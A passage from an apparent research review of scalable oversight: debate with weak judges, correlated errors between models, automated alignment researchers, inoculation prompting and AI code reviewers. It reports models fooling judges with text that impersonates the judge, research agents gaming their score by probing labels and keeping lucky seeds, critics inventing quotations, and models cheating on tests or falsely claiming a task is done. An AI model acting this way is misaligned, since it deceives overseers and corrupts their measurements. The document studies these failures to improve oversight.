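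Some of that advantage probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge couldn't see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

The comparison with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in all three of these studies, judges did worse under consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A consultant free to choose its answer would usually defend one it believed, which would make consultancy harder for debate to outperform.

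Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both advantages in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The judge saw the whole problem, and a proposer defended its own solution. In debate, a critic also took part and could agree or disagree. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and tested five pairs of models. They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

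| Debater / judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
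| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The Gemini pair had the widest gap in ability and one of the largest gains, while the gpt-oss pair had a narrow gap and gained almost nothing. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution and the judge checked what the critic had written. The judges that failed mostly summarised the criticism rather than checking it. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had verified the solution 67–82% of the time under consultancy, but only 16–31% of the time when a critic was added.

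In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected about as many correct solutions as before, so they had not simply become more suspicious. The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all the gain. A developer could save money by leaving out the rebuttals, though the result would be closer to a second reviewer than a debate. A later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds mathematics and describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Five pairs are too few to establish where that minimum lies.

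People may be better judges than small models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people online for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. In the main debate experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims over three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

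A final accuracy of 57.6% is still poor when guessing gives 50%, but the more confident judgements were more reliable. When Carro and colleagues kept only those in which people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, about 28% of the total, accuracy was 75%. An overseer could accept these and send the rest to an expert, if experts are available.

Model judges had mixed results on the same debates. Without an implanted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, the only significant gain among five proprietary models. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite significant. All three small open models became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. The small models were much weaker than the debaters, but the human participants also knew much less about these topics than the debaters did, and debate helped them. The earlier *AI Debate Aids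 Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AI judges given human profiles and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy on claims about COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for people.

### Debate during training

A judge that does well on a fixed set of debates may do worse once a model trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a judge model's verdict serves as the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that earned reward when the judge rejected the solution.

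Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy rose more slowly and then stayed near its peak.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
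| Weaker judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, but they measure from the result of supervision by the judge alone, whereas Burns and colleagues measured from the weak supervisor's own score. The judge solved 66.7% of the problems itself. Measured from that score, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is about 0.76 with debate and about 0.56 with the judge alone. The difference of two percentage points in accuracy matters less than training stability, since a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

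The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The model then learned to fool it faster, with or without a critic. Letting the model answer the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. More debate can therefore make up for some of the difference in ability, although the critic often won by inventing quotations and the model replied in capital letters.

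The benefit depended on keeping critiques short. Without a word limit, the critic wrote long arguments and won almost every time, because the judge favoured them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such restrictions probably leads to fooling the judge by default. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 made answers more accurate but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

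### Overseers that share the errors of the overseen

A judge can't correct a mistake that it would make itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, after allowing for chance. The basic formula is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were unrelated. If they match on 91% instead, they exceed that baseline by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every option.

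Researchers had nine models judge other models' answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. Choosing a judge from another company does not solve the problem if its errors are similar to those of the model it judges.

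Strong models also gained less from weak supervisors that were more similar to them. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. On average, the strong model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after training on labels from a supervisor that scored 79.2%. Training on correct labels raised it to 86.3%, which makes the average PGR about 0.46.

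Part of this improvement came from knowledge the supervisor had and the strong model lacked. On questions that the supervisor got right but even the model trained on correct labels got wrong, the weakly supervised model answered 42% correctly. A supervisor that is less accurate overall can therefore still improve a stronger model, provided it makes different mistakes.

Models' mistakes may become more alike as the models improve. Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. But each comparison paired models of similar ability. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models agreed less with a given supervisor than smaller ones did, so a wide gap in ability may reduce the overlap in mistakes. The leaderboard trend is therefore more worrying for a judge that is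 only slightly weaker than the model it checks. The trend is also a correlation from multiple-choice tests, so it provides little direct evidence about long answers or deliberate deception.

Shared errors also limit how much an extra judge can add. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time will reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues found no significant benefit from using seven model judges instead of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges came from different model families and had different personas, but it did not improve panels made only of Claude Sonnet 4. Human judges did best when the researchers combined their separate votes, weighted by confidence, which gave 65.3% accuracy.

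### From experiments to production use

These are all announced results. None of the experiments measured how many real errors an overseer caught in production traffic, or whether a company's released model behaved better because of nested oversight or debate. Even the Gemini experiment was a research run that used one kind of task.

As with PGR, scoring these overseers required known answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account of the Google DeepMind work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that much of the behaviour people care about is harder to check. For example, a coding agent should write code that others can maintain, as well as code that passes its tests. An overseer's success on mathematics may not carry over to judging maintainability, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to spot in such judgements.

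Everyday use also looks more like consultancy than debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Consultancy did not help people in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but the consultant there defended a false claim half the time. A deployed model will be wrong at some other rate, and sometimes without trying to persuade anyone, so neither 48.8% nor 57.6% is an estimate of how well users catch mistakes.

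Human time would matter too. A debate in that experiment could run to 600 words, which takes two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reviewing 10,000 debates of that length a day would take more than 400 hours. Using model judges would save that time, but their results were less consistent.

A developer could check some of this before using debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers on the intended kind of task, and whether the judge verifies the criticism. For production use, that would require a sample of real tasks whose answers experts had already checked.

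## Do methods that win in research work in production training?

Anthropic made the best-documented attempt to move a weak-to-strong method from research into production training. In April 2026 it described how nine AI agents searched for better methods on small models, and how one of those methods performed on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model.

### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as agents. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and the agents shared findings on a forum. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The Qwen models' task was reward modelling, which here meant predicting which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Burns and colleagues' methods had done worst on this kind of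 task.

The agents could not see the correct labels. They sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR, and they could do this as often as they liked.

| | Human researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Two people for seven days | Nine agents for five days, 800 hours in total |
| Methods | Four published methods, tuned by hand | Any the agents could devise |
| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

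The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. That comes to about 800 hours, far more than the 112 that two people would put in working eight hours a day for a week. The agents also kept whatever scored best on a test set they could query without limit, so selection probably accounts for part of the 0.97.

For a fairer test, the researchers applied the two best methods to tasks that the agents had not optimised for, checking mathematical solutions and checking code. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the top method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still double the human result. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's own predictions before training, which were much poorer for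 code.

Some agents raised the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the weak supervisor.
- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.
- Agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation.
- Agents changed their answer to a single test question, watched whether the PGR rose, and so worked out the correct label.

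None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

For the production trial, Wen and colleagues chose EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the laboratory. They applied it to comparisons of chat replies, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure. The best configuration improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

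Anthropic's summary calls the method in this trial the agents' "most effective", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had failed in production. But the research post identifies the method as EM posterior, which had scored 0.78 before the fall in production. The method that scored 0.97 has no reported production result.

EM posterior treats each label from the weak model as possibly wrong. It measures how strongly the large model favours one reply over the other before any fine-tuning, and estimates how reliable the weak model is on different kinds of example. It combines the two using Bayes' rule to produce corrected labels, then trains the large model on them. The method then repeats the correction using the newly trained model.

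Suppose the weak model is right 70% of the time and prefers reply A. If the large model puts the chance that B is better at 90%, the combined probability for A is

(0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

and the label changes to B. If the large model puts B at only 52%, the probability for A is 0.68 and the weak model's label stands. When most of the large model's preferences are that faint, the method does little more than train on the weak labels.

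Wen and colleagues think this is what went wrong, because Sonnet 4's base model had only weak preferences on the production data. They suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, since they had the model answer with a single letter, A or B, and did not try letting it reason first. They also concede that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data where the agents found them.

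The trial makes a large gain from this version of the method unlikely, but cannot exclude a small one. It also can't show that model size caused the failure, because the model family, the data and the training system also changed. Readers can't convert the 0.5 points into a PGR to compare with 0.78, because the researchers give no weak or ceiling scores for the trial. This was a single trial of one method, and the method's developers think they could fix the cause of the failure.

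### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next study of automated researchers, published in August 2026, had stronger safeguards against narrow wins. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. The agents trained open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes on one GPU and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

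The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

For each problem, the researchers hid one extra benchmark from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered. When teams working on jailbreaks optimised only one, their winning methods produced an average change of almost zero on three others.

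Chen and colleagues also used Petri to audit methods from different parts of the ranking on two problems. In Petri, one AI model improvises conversations to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge model grades the result from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst.

| | Untrained model | Middle-ranked method | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

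Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking, and further gains on the benchmarks added little. The researchers audited too few methods to tell whether the benefit levels off.

For a human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest.

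The winning methods may have made the models less useful. Scores on an instruction-following test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. Chen and colleagues meant to reject methods that damaged general ability, but with only 200 test items, their check could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

Their experiment closest to production used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. A less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours building training data for it and tried more than 50 solutions. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model.

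That is a much better result than the Sonnet 4 trial's, but the measures differ. Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten problems. The released model's training had to serve many other purposes. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they report no results from real use.

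### Training without human labels

A different method did well on Sonnet 4 a year earlier. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training examples, with no human or weaker model as supervisor. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels and keeps revising them to maximise

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

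where α sets the balance between the two terms. Mutual predictability is high if the model can infer each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept the model already has. Contradictions include labelling A better than B and B better than A.

With Llama models, this worked about as well as training on correct labels, scoring 90.9% against 92.0% on common misconceptions and 77.0% against 78.1% on checking mathematics. It reached 68.0% on judging which reply was more helpful and harmless, compared with 65.5% for training on crowdworkers' labels. The researchers thought the results looked too good to be true, so one of them independently replicated the findings on another model with different code.

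They then used the Claude Sonnet 4 base model to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. A second assistant had a reward model trained on production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored similarly on average. The one without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, perhaps because the human labels were better for those two subjects.

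This is good evidence that the method can work on a commercial-scale model. It is weaker evidence about delivered performance, because the scores came from another reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, not from users. Over-optimisation may have inflated the scores, although the same reward model scored both assistants.

The result also makes the explanation for the failed EM posterior trial more plausible. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that pretrained models were often no better than chance when asked to judge without examples, but could produce accurate labels when they considered many examples together. Sonnet 4 may therefore have had the knowledge that the later trial failed to draw out. The two experiments used different data and measures, so this is only suggestive.

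Unsupervised labelling cannot teach a model a developer preference that it has no reason to guess. In one test, the researchers pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance. A company's rules about what its assistant should refuse could pose the same problem where they differ from common ideas of harm.

### Asking for bad behaviour during training

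Inoculation prompting has gone further and has been used to train released models. It is meant for training data that teaches a bad habit along with a useful skill. During training, developers add an instruction to do the bad thing, such as exploit a faulty test, and they remove the instruction afterward. The model learns to link the habit to the instruction, so it shows the habit much less when the instruction is absent.

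One of two 2025 papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*, the one about instructing models to misbehave, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on programs that cheated their tests. When the training prompts included an instruction to misbehave, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs than it did after the same training without the instruction. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning on two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both cheated nearly 100% of the time during training, when the prompt described a loophole, and almost never once the description was removed.

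However, the model can still show the unwanted behaviour. In the *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) paper on eliciting traits, telling the model that it was evil easily brought the behaviour back. In a model trained on insecure code, even a prompt saying that it wrote secure code brought back some of it.

Citing Anthropic's risk reports, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) says that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. The paper does not say how much the technique changed either model. It also cites work in which inoculation prompting gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

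Ordinary inoculation trains a model with an English instruction, and users can revive the misaligned behaviour by typing that instruction. Researchers tried to prevent this by replacing the instruction with an invented token that nobody can type. In their main tests, on models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, typing the original instruction produced misaligned answers 12–32% of the time in models trained with an improved form of ordinary inoculation, and at most 8% of the time in models trained with the token. The token method failed on sycophancy and harassment.

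| Method | Announced performance | Closest evidence to production |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' top weak-to-strong method | PGR of 0.97 on small models | None reported |
| EM posterior | PGR of 0.78 on small models | Gain of 0.5 points on Sonnet 4, within noise |
| Automated work on ten failures | 26–96% of the distance closed on small models | 65% on an early Opus 4.8, against 72% for the released model |
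| Unsupervised elicitation | Close to training on correct labels on two tasks | Similar average score to human labels on Sonnet 4 |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost no cheating without the instruction in two small models | Used in training Opus 4.6; size of effect not given |

### Could errors in automated research go unnoticed?

In the weak-to-strong study, researchers detected the agents' tricks by using known answers and found the poor transfer through a production trial. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such checks will be missing where they matter most. They consider a future in which AI agents do much of the work of deciding whether the next, more capable model is safe, and they assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage that work.

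The argument begins with judgements that have no clear criteria and that people systematically get wrong, such as how well a laboratory test of honesty predicts honesty in use. Agents trained on human feedback will learn those errors. Because the training rewards work that reviewers approve, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people would not, produce more work than people can read carefully, and eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

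Sound studies can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false and would make them all misleading if it were, the chance is at least 5%. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions.

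In most sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment researchers cannot rely on this, since they might discover the error only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

The Anthropic studies support parts of this argument. Nobody foresaw how the weak-to-strong agents would game their score. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most of which involved agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The agents were also Claude Opus 4.8, and Goel and colleagues found that models judge similar models too favourably, so 2.4% is better read as the rate of detected cheating than as the total rate. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

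The studies do not test the central claim, because the agents in both worked on problems with a measurable score. People still had to judge what the score meant. Without the trial on Sonnet 4, a reader could easily have taken the 0.97 as evidence that weak-to-strong supervision was nearly solved.

Bowkis and colleagues have less evidence that errors made by AIs doing research are harder to find than those made by human researchers. They give reasons to expect this but no measured comparison. They cite findings that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. Those figures show that models make serious errors, but they come from cases where somebody noticed the error.

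Automation could also make some errors easier to find. Agents can record every failed experiment, which people seldom publish, and their work is easy to repeat. Chen and colleagues had each agent describe its method before seeing any result, so it could not invent a justification afterwards. These measures help with mistakes in a single study but do much less about a shared assumption, because a copy of the same model repeating the study will probably make the same assumption.

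Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could settle some of this. Non-experts could review agents' work on questions that experts can already answer, or agents could continue real research projects whose outcomes they have not seen. Another team could have an agent hide errors in a set of papers and ask reviewers, with AI help, to find them. The share of errors they found would measure the recall of research review.

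## How well do AI code reviewers perform in daily use?

Software teams usually have a second programmer check a change before it becomes part of a product. The author submits the change as a pull request, and the reviewer comments on it and approves or rejects it. AI models now do much of this reviewing, which makes it one of the few kinds of scalable oversight with figures from daily use. OpenAI published results for a research model in 2024 and for a product in 2025, so readers can follow the idea from research to product.

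### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to help the people who grade ChatGPT's answers for RLHF by pointing out errors.

To count the bugs that a critic missed, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning.

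CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who were experienced contractors from the pool that graded ChatGPT's answers and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters who did not know the source preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, compared with 63% on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. Most of CriticGPT's training used inserted bugs, which may explain part of the drop. ChatGPT's own errors were also easier for people to find, since a person had already caught each of them.

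The researchers also tried CriticGPT on training answers that one rater had marked "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater did so for 6% of flawless answers. This comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged. If it had flagged a quarter of the answers, the substantially lowered ratings would have made up 6% of the total.

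CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. To control the balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people alone and invented fewer problems than the model alone. The researchers did not test whether better critiques led to a better ChatGPT, because repeating the whole training process would have been very expensive. The code samples were also short, and the critic could not look at other files.

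### From critic to product

OpenAI later concluded that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes CriticGPT's successor. Trębacz worked on both reviewers. The new one is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same underlying model writes and reviews code.

Most earlier AI reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code, so they could miss conflicts with other parts of the program. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to all of a project's files and let it run code, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Further training for code review made incorrect and unimportant comments even less common.

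OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision, on the grounds that developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy. The reviewer should make a comment only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

value = P × saved − check − (1 − P) × false alarm

Here P is the probability that the comment is correct, "saved" is the work that a correct comment avoids, "check" is the work of having a person verify the comment, and "false alarm" is the extra damage if the comment is wrong. The table gives invented examples in minutes of work, with 5 minutes for the check and 10 for a false alarm.

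| Possible comment | P | Saved if correct | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable bug | 50% | 60 | +20 |
| Doubtful bug | 20% | 60 | −1 |
| Definite typo | 100% | 2 | −3 |
| Unlikely but serious security flaw | 5% | 600 | +15.5 |

A comment is worth making when P is above (check + false alarm) ÷ (saved + false alarm). This threshold is about 21% for the ordinary bug and 2.5% for the security flaw. A reviewer using the 2.5% threshold could be wrong in up to 39 of every 40 security warnings, and developers would probably start to ignore them, so the harm from a false alarm depends on how many others there have been.

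The result also depends on whose losses are counted. A flaw that exposes customers' data may take the developer an afternoon to handle but harm the customers far more, so a reviewer tuned to save the developer time would too often leave such flaws unreported.

OpenAI uses different settings when it trains models to write code. Automated checks then serve as the reward, and they can be oversensitive because no person has to read each alarm. Recall measured during training therefore does not reliably predict the product's recall.

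### What the deployed reviewer's figures measure

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues report that code authors, apparently OpenAI's own engineers, changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. More than 80% of the reactions users left on its comments were positive.

| | CriticGPT (2024) | Codex reviewer (2025) |
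|---|---|---|
| Announced performance | Preferred to human critiques in 63% of cases with natural errors | Fewer incorrect comments than GPT-5 without review training |
| Delivered performance | None | Code changed after 52.7% of comments |
| Recall in real use | None | Not reported |

The share of comments that lead to changes is closer to precision than to recall. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments and developers fix a real bug after 53 of them. The reviewer caught 88% of the bugs if the code contained 60 and 11% if it contained 500, but the published figure would be 53% either way. The figure can also rise while the reviewer gets worse at finding bugs. If the reviewer made only its 50 most confident comments and 40 led to fixes, the share would rise to 80%, but it would miss 13 more bugs.

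A code change also doesn't prove that the comment was right. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested GitHub Copilot's code review with two of Anthropic's models, Haiku and Sonnet, as the programmers. On five pull requests that needed no repair, each model edited the code after Copilot's comments in 12 of 15 runs. Human programmers may be more sceptical, but OpenAI says its engineers often use Codex to make the changes. On defective pull requests, Copilot's review did not significantly increase the share of faults that the models repaired. The paper promotes a rival method, and Copilot had no custom instructions.

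The OpenAI reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The reviewer may be wrong more often about AI-written code, or people may care less about fixing code they did not write. OpenAI considers the two figures similar enough to suggest that oversight is not getting much weaker. But Goel and colleagues' work on similar models suggests that a model reviewing its own code may overlook a bug for the same reason it wrote it, and these figures do not include bugs the reviewer missed.

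OpenAI measured recall in a controlled test, using problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computation, its recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test probably overstates recall at every level of computation, because it includes no bugs that the earlier reviewer missed.

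### Independent evidence

Developers' replies also provide evidence, but few developers reply. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 public projects up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments they answered and rejected 56.3%, often because the supposed problem was not real, had already been dealt with or was outside the purpose of the change. The rest led to discussion.

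These percentages cover only the 31,073 comments, out of 332,693, that received replies. Developers who didn't reply may have fixed the code or ignored the comment. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3% to 94%, depending on how many of the unanswered comments were accepted. Comparing 36.4% with OpenAI's 52.7% therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) came closer to measuring recall. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues wrote an automatic test for each of 234 problems that human reviewers had raised in 184 real pull requests. Every test failed on the original code and passed once somebody had fixed the problem. Four AI tools then reviewed the same pull requests, and a coding agent revised the code using only their comments. A tool received credit for a problem if the revised code passed the test for that problem.

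| Tool | Comments per pull request | Human-raised problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% |
| All four together | | 41.5% |

Codex had the lowest score and made by far the fewest comments, as expected of a reviewer trained for precision. It fixed one known problem for about every 7 comments, compared with one for about every 18 from Claude Code. The four tools missed most of what people had noticed, but two of the researchers read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% of them useful.

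The benchmark gives a tool no credit for finding bugs that human reviewers missed, so these scores don't measure recall for all bugs. About 82% of the tests inspect the text of the code instead of running it, so they can reject a different solution to the same problem. In one case, a human reviewer wanted to remove a 200-character limit. Claude Code noticed the limit but suggested raising it to 400, and the test counted this as a failure. On the 42 tests that ran the code, Codex, Claude Code and PR-Agent each scored 38.1%.

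### Approval without a human reviewer at Meta

The tools above advise people, who decide whether to accept a change. Meta's RADAR system can approve some changes and add them to the company's code without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them. Developers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and production incidents were one fiftieth as common.

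Much of this difference could come from how the changes were chosen. RADAR accepts automated changes only from approved sources. Meta's main AI system for editing code works from preset instructions, and each set of instructions must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and had few of its changes reversed. A separate model then ranks every change by risk. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. The limit is 20% for most AI-written changes and 50% for those from sources with a strong record. A language model then reads the change and approves it only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no sign of risk. The safe categories include formatting, documentation and the removal of unused code.

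The risk ranking alone could produce a large difference in incident rates. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would have an incident rate about one thirteenth as high, even before any review. If the safest half of changes caused 2% of all incidents, its rate would be one forty-ninth of the other half's. A ratio of one fiftieth is therefore possible even if the language model's review adds nothing.

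Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that they have no causal estimate. Beyond the ratios, they report seeing no decline in safety when Meta relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, although they do not give separate incident rates for the two periods. Experts also examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. A stronger test would be to randomly assign some of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers instead.

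The low incident rate is still a real result for the whole system, and careful selection is a sensible way to save reviewers' time. But the rate doesn't show that the language model could safely review riskier changes, or that another company could copy the reviewer without the filters. The paper also reports that the median time to complete a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure probably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

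### What happens to human review

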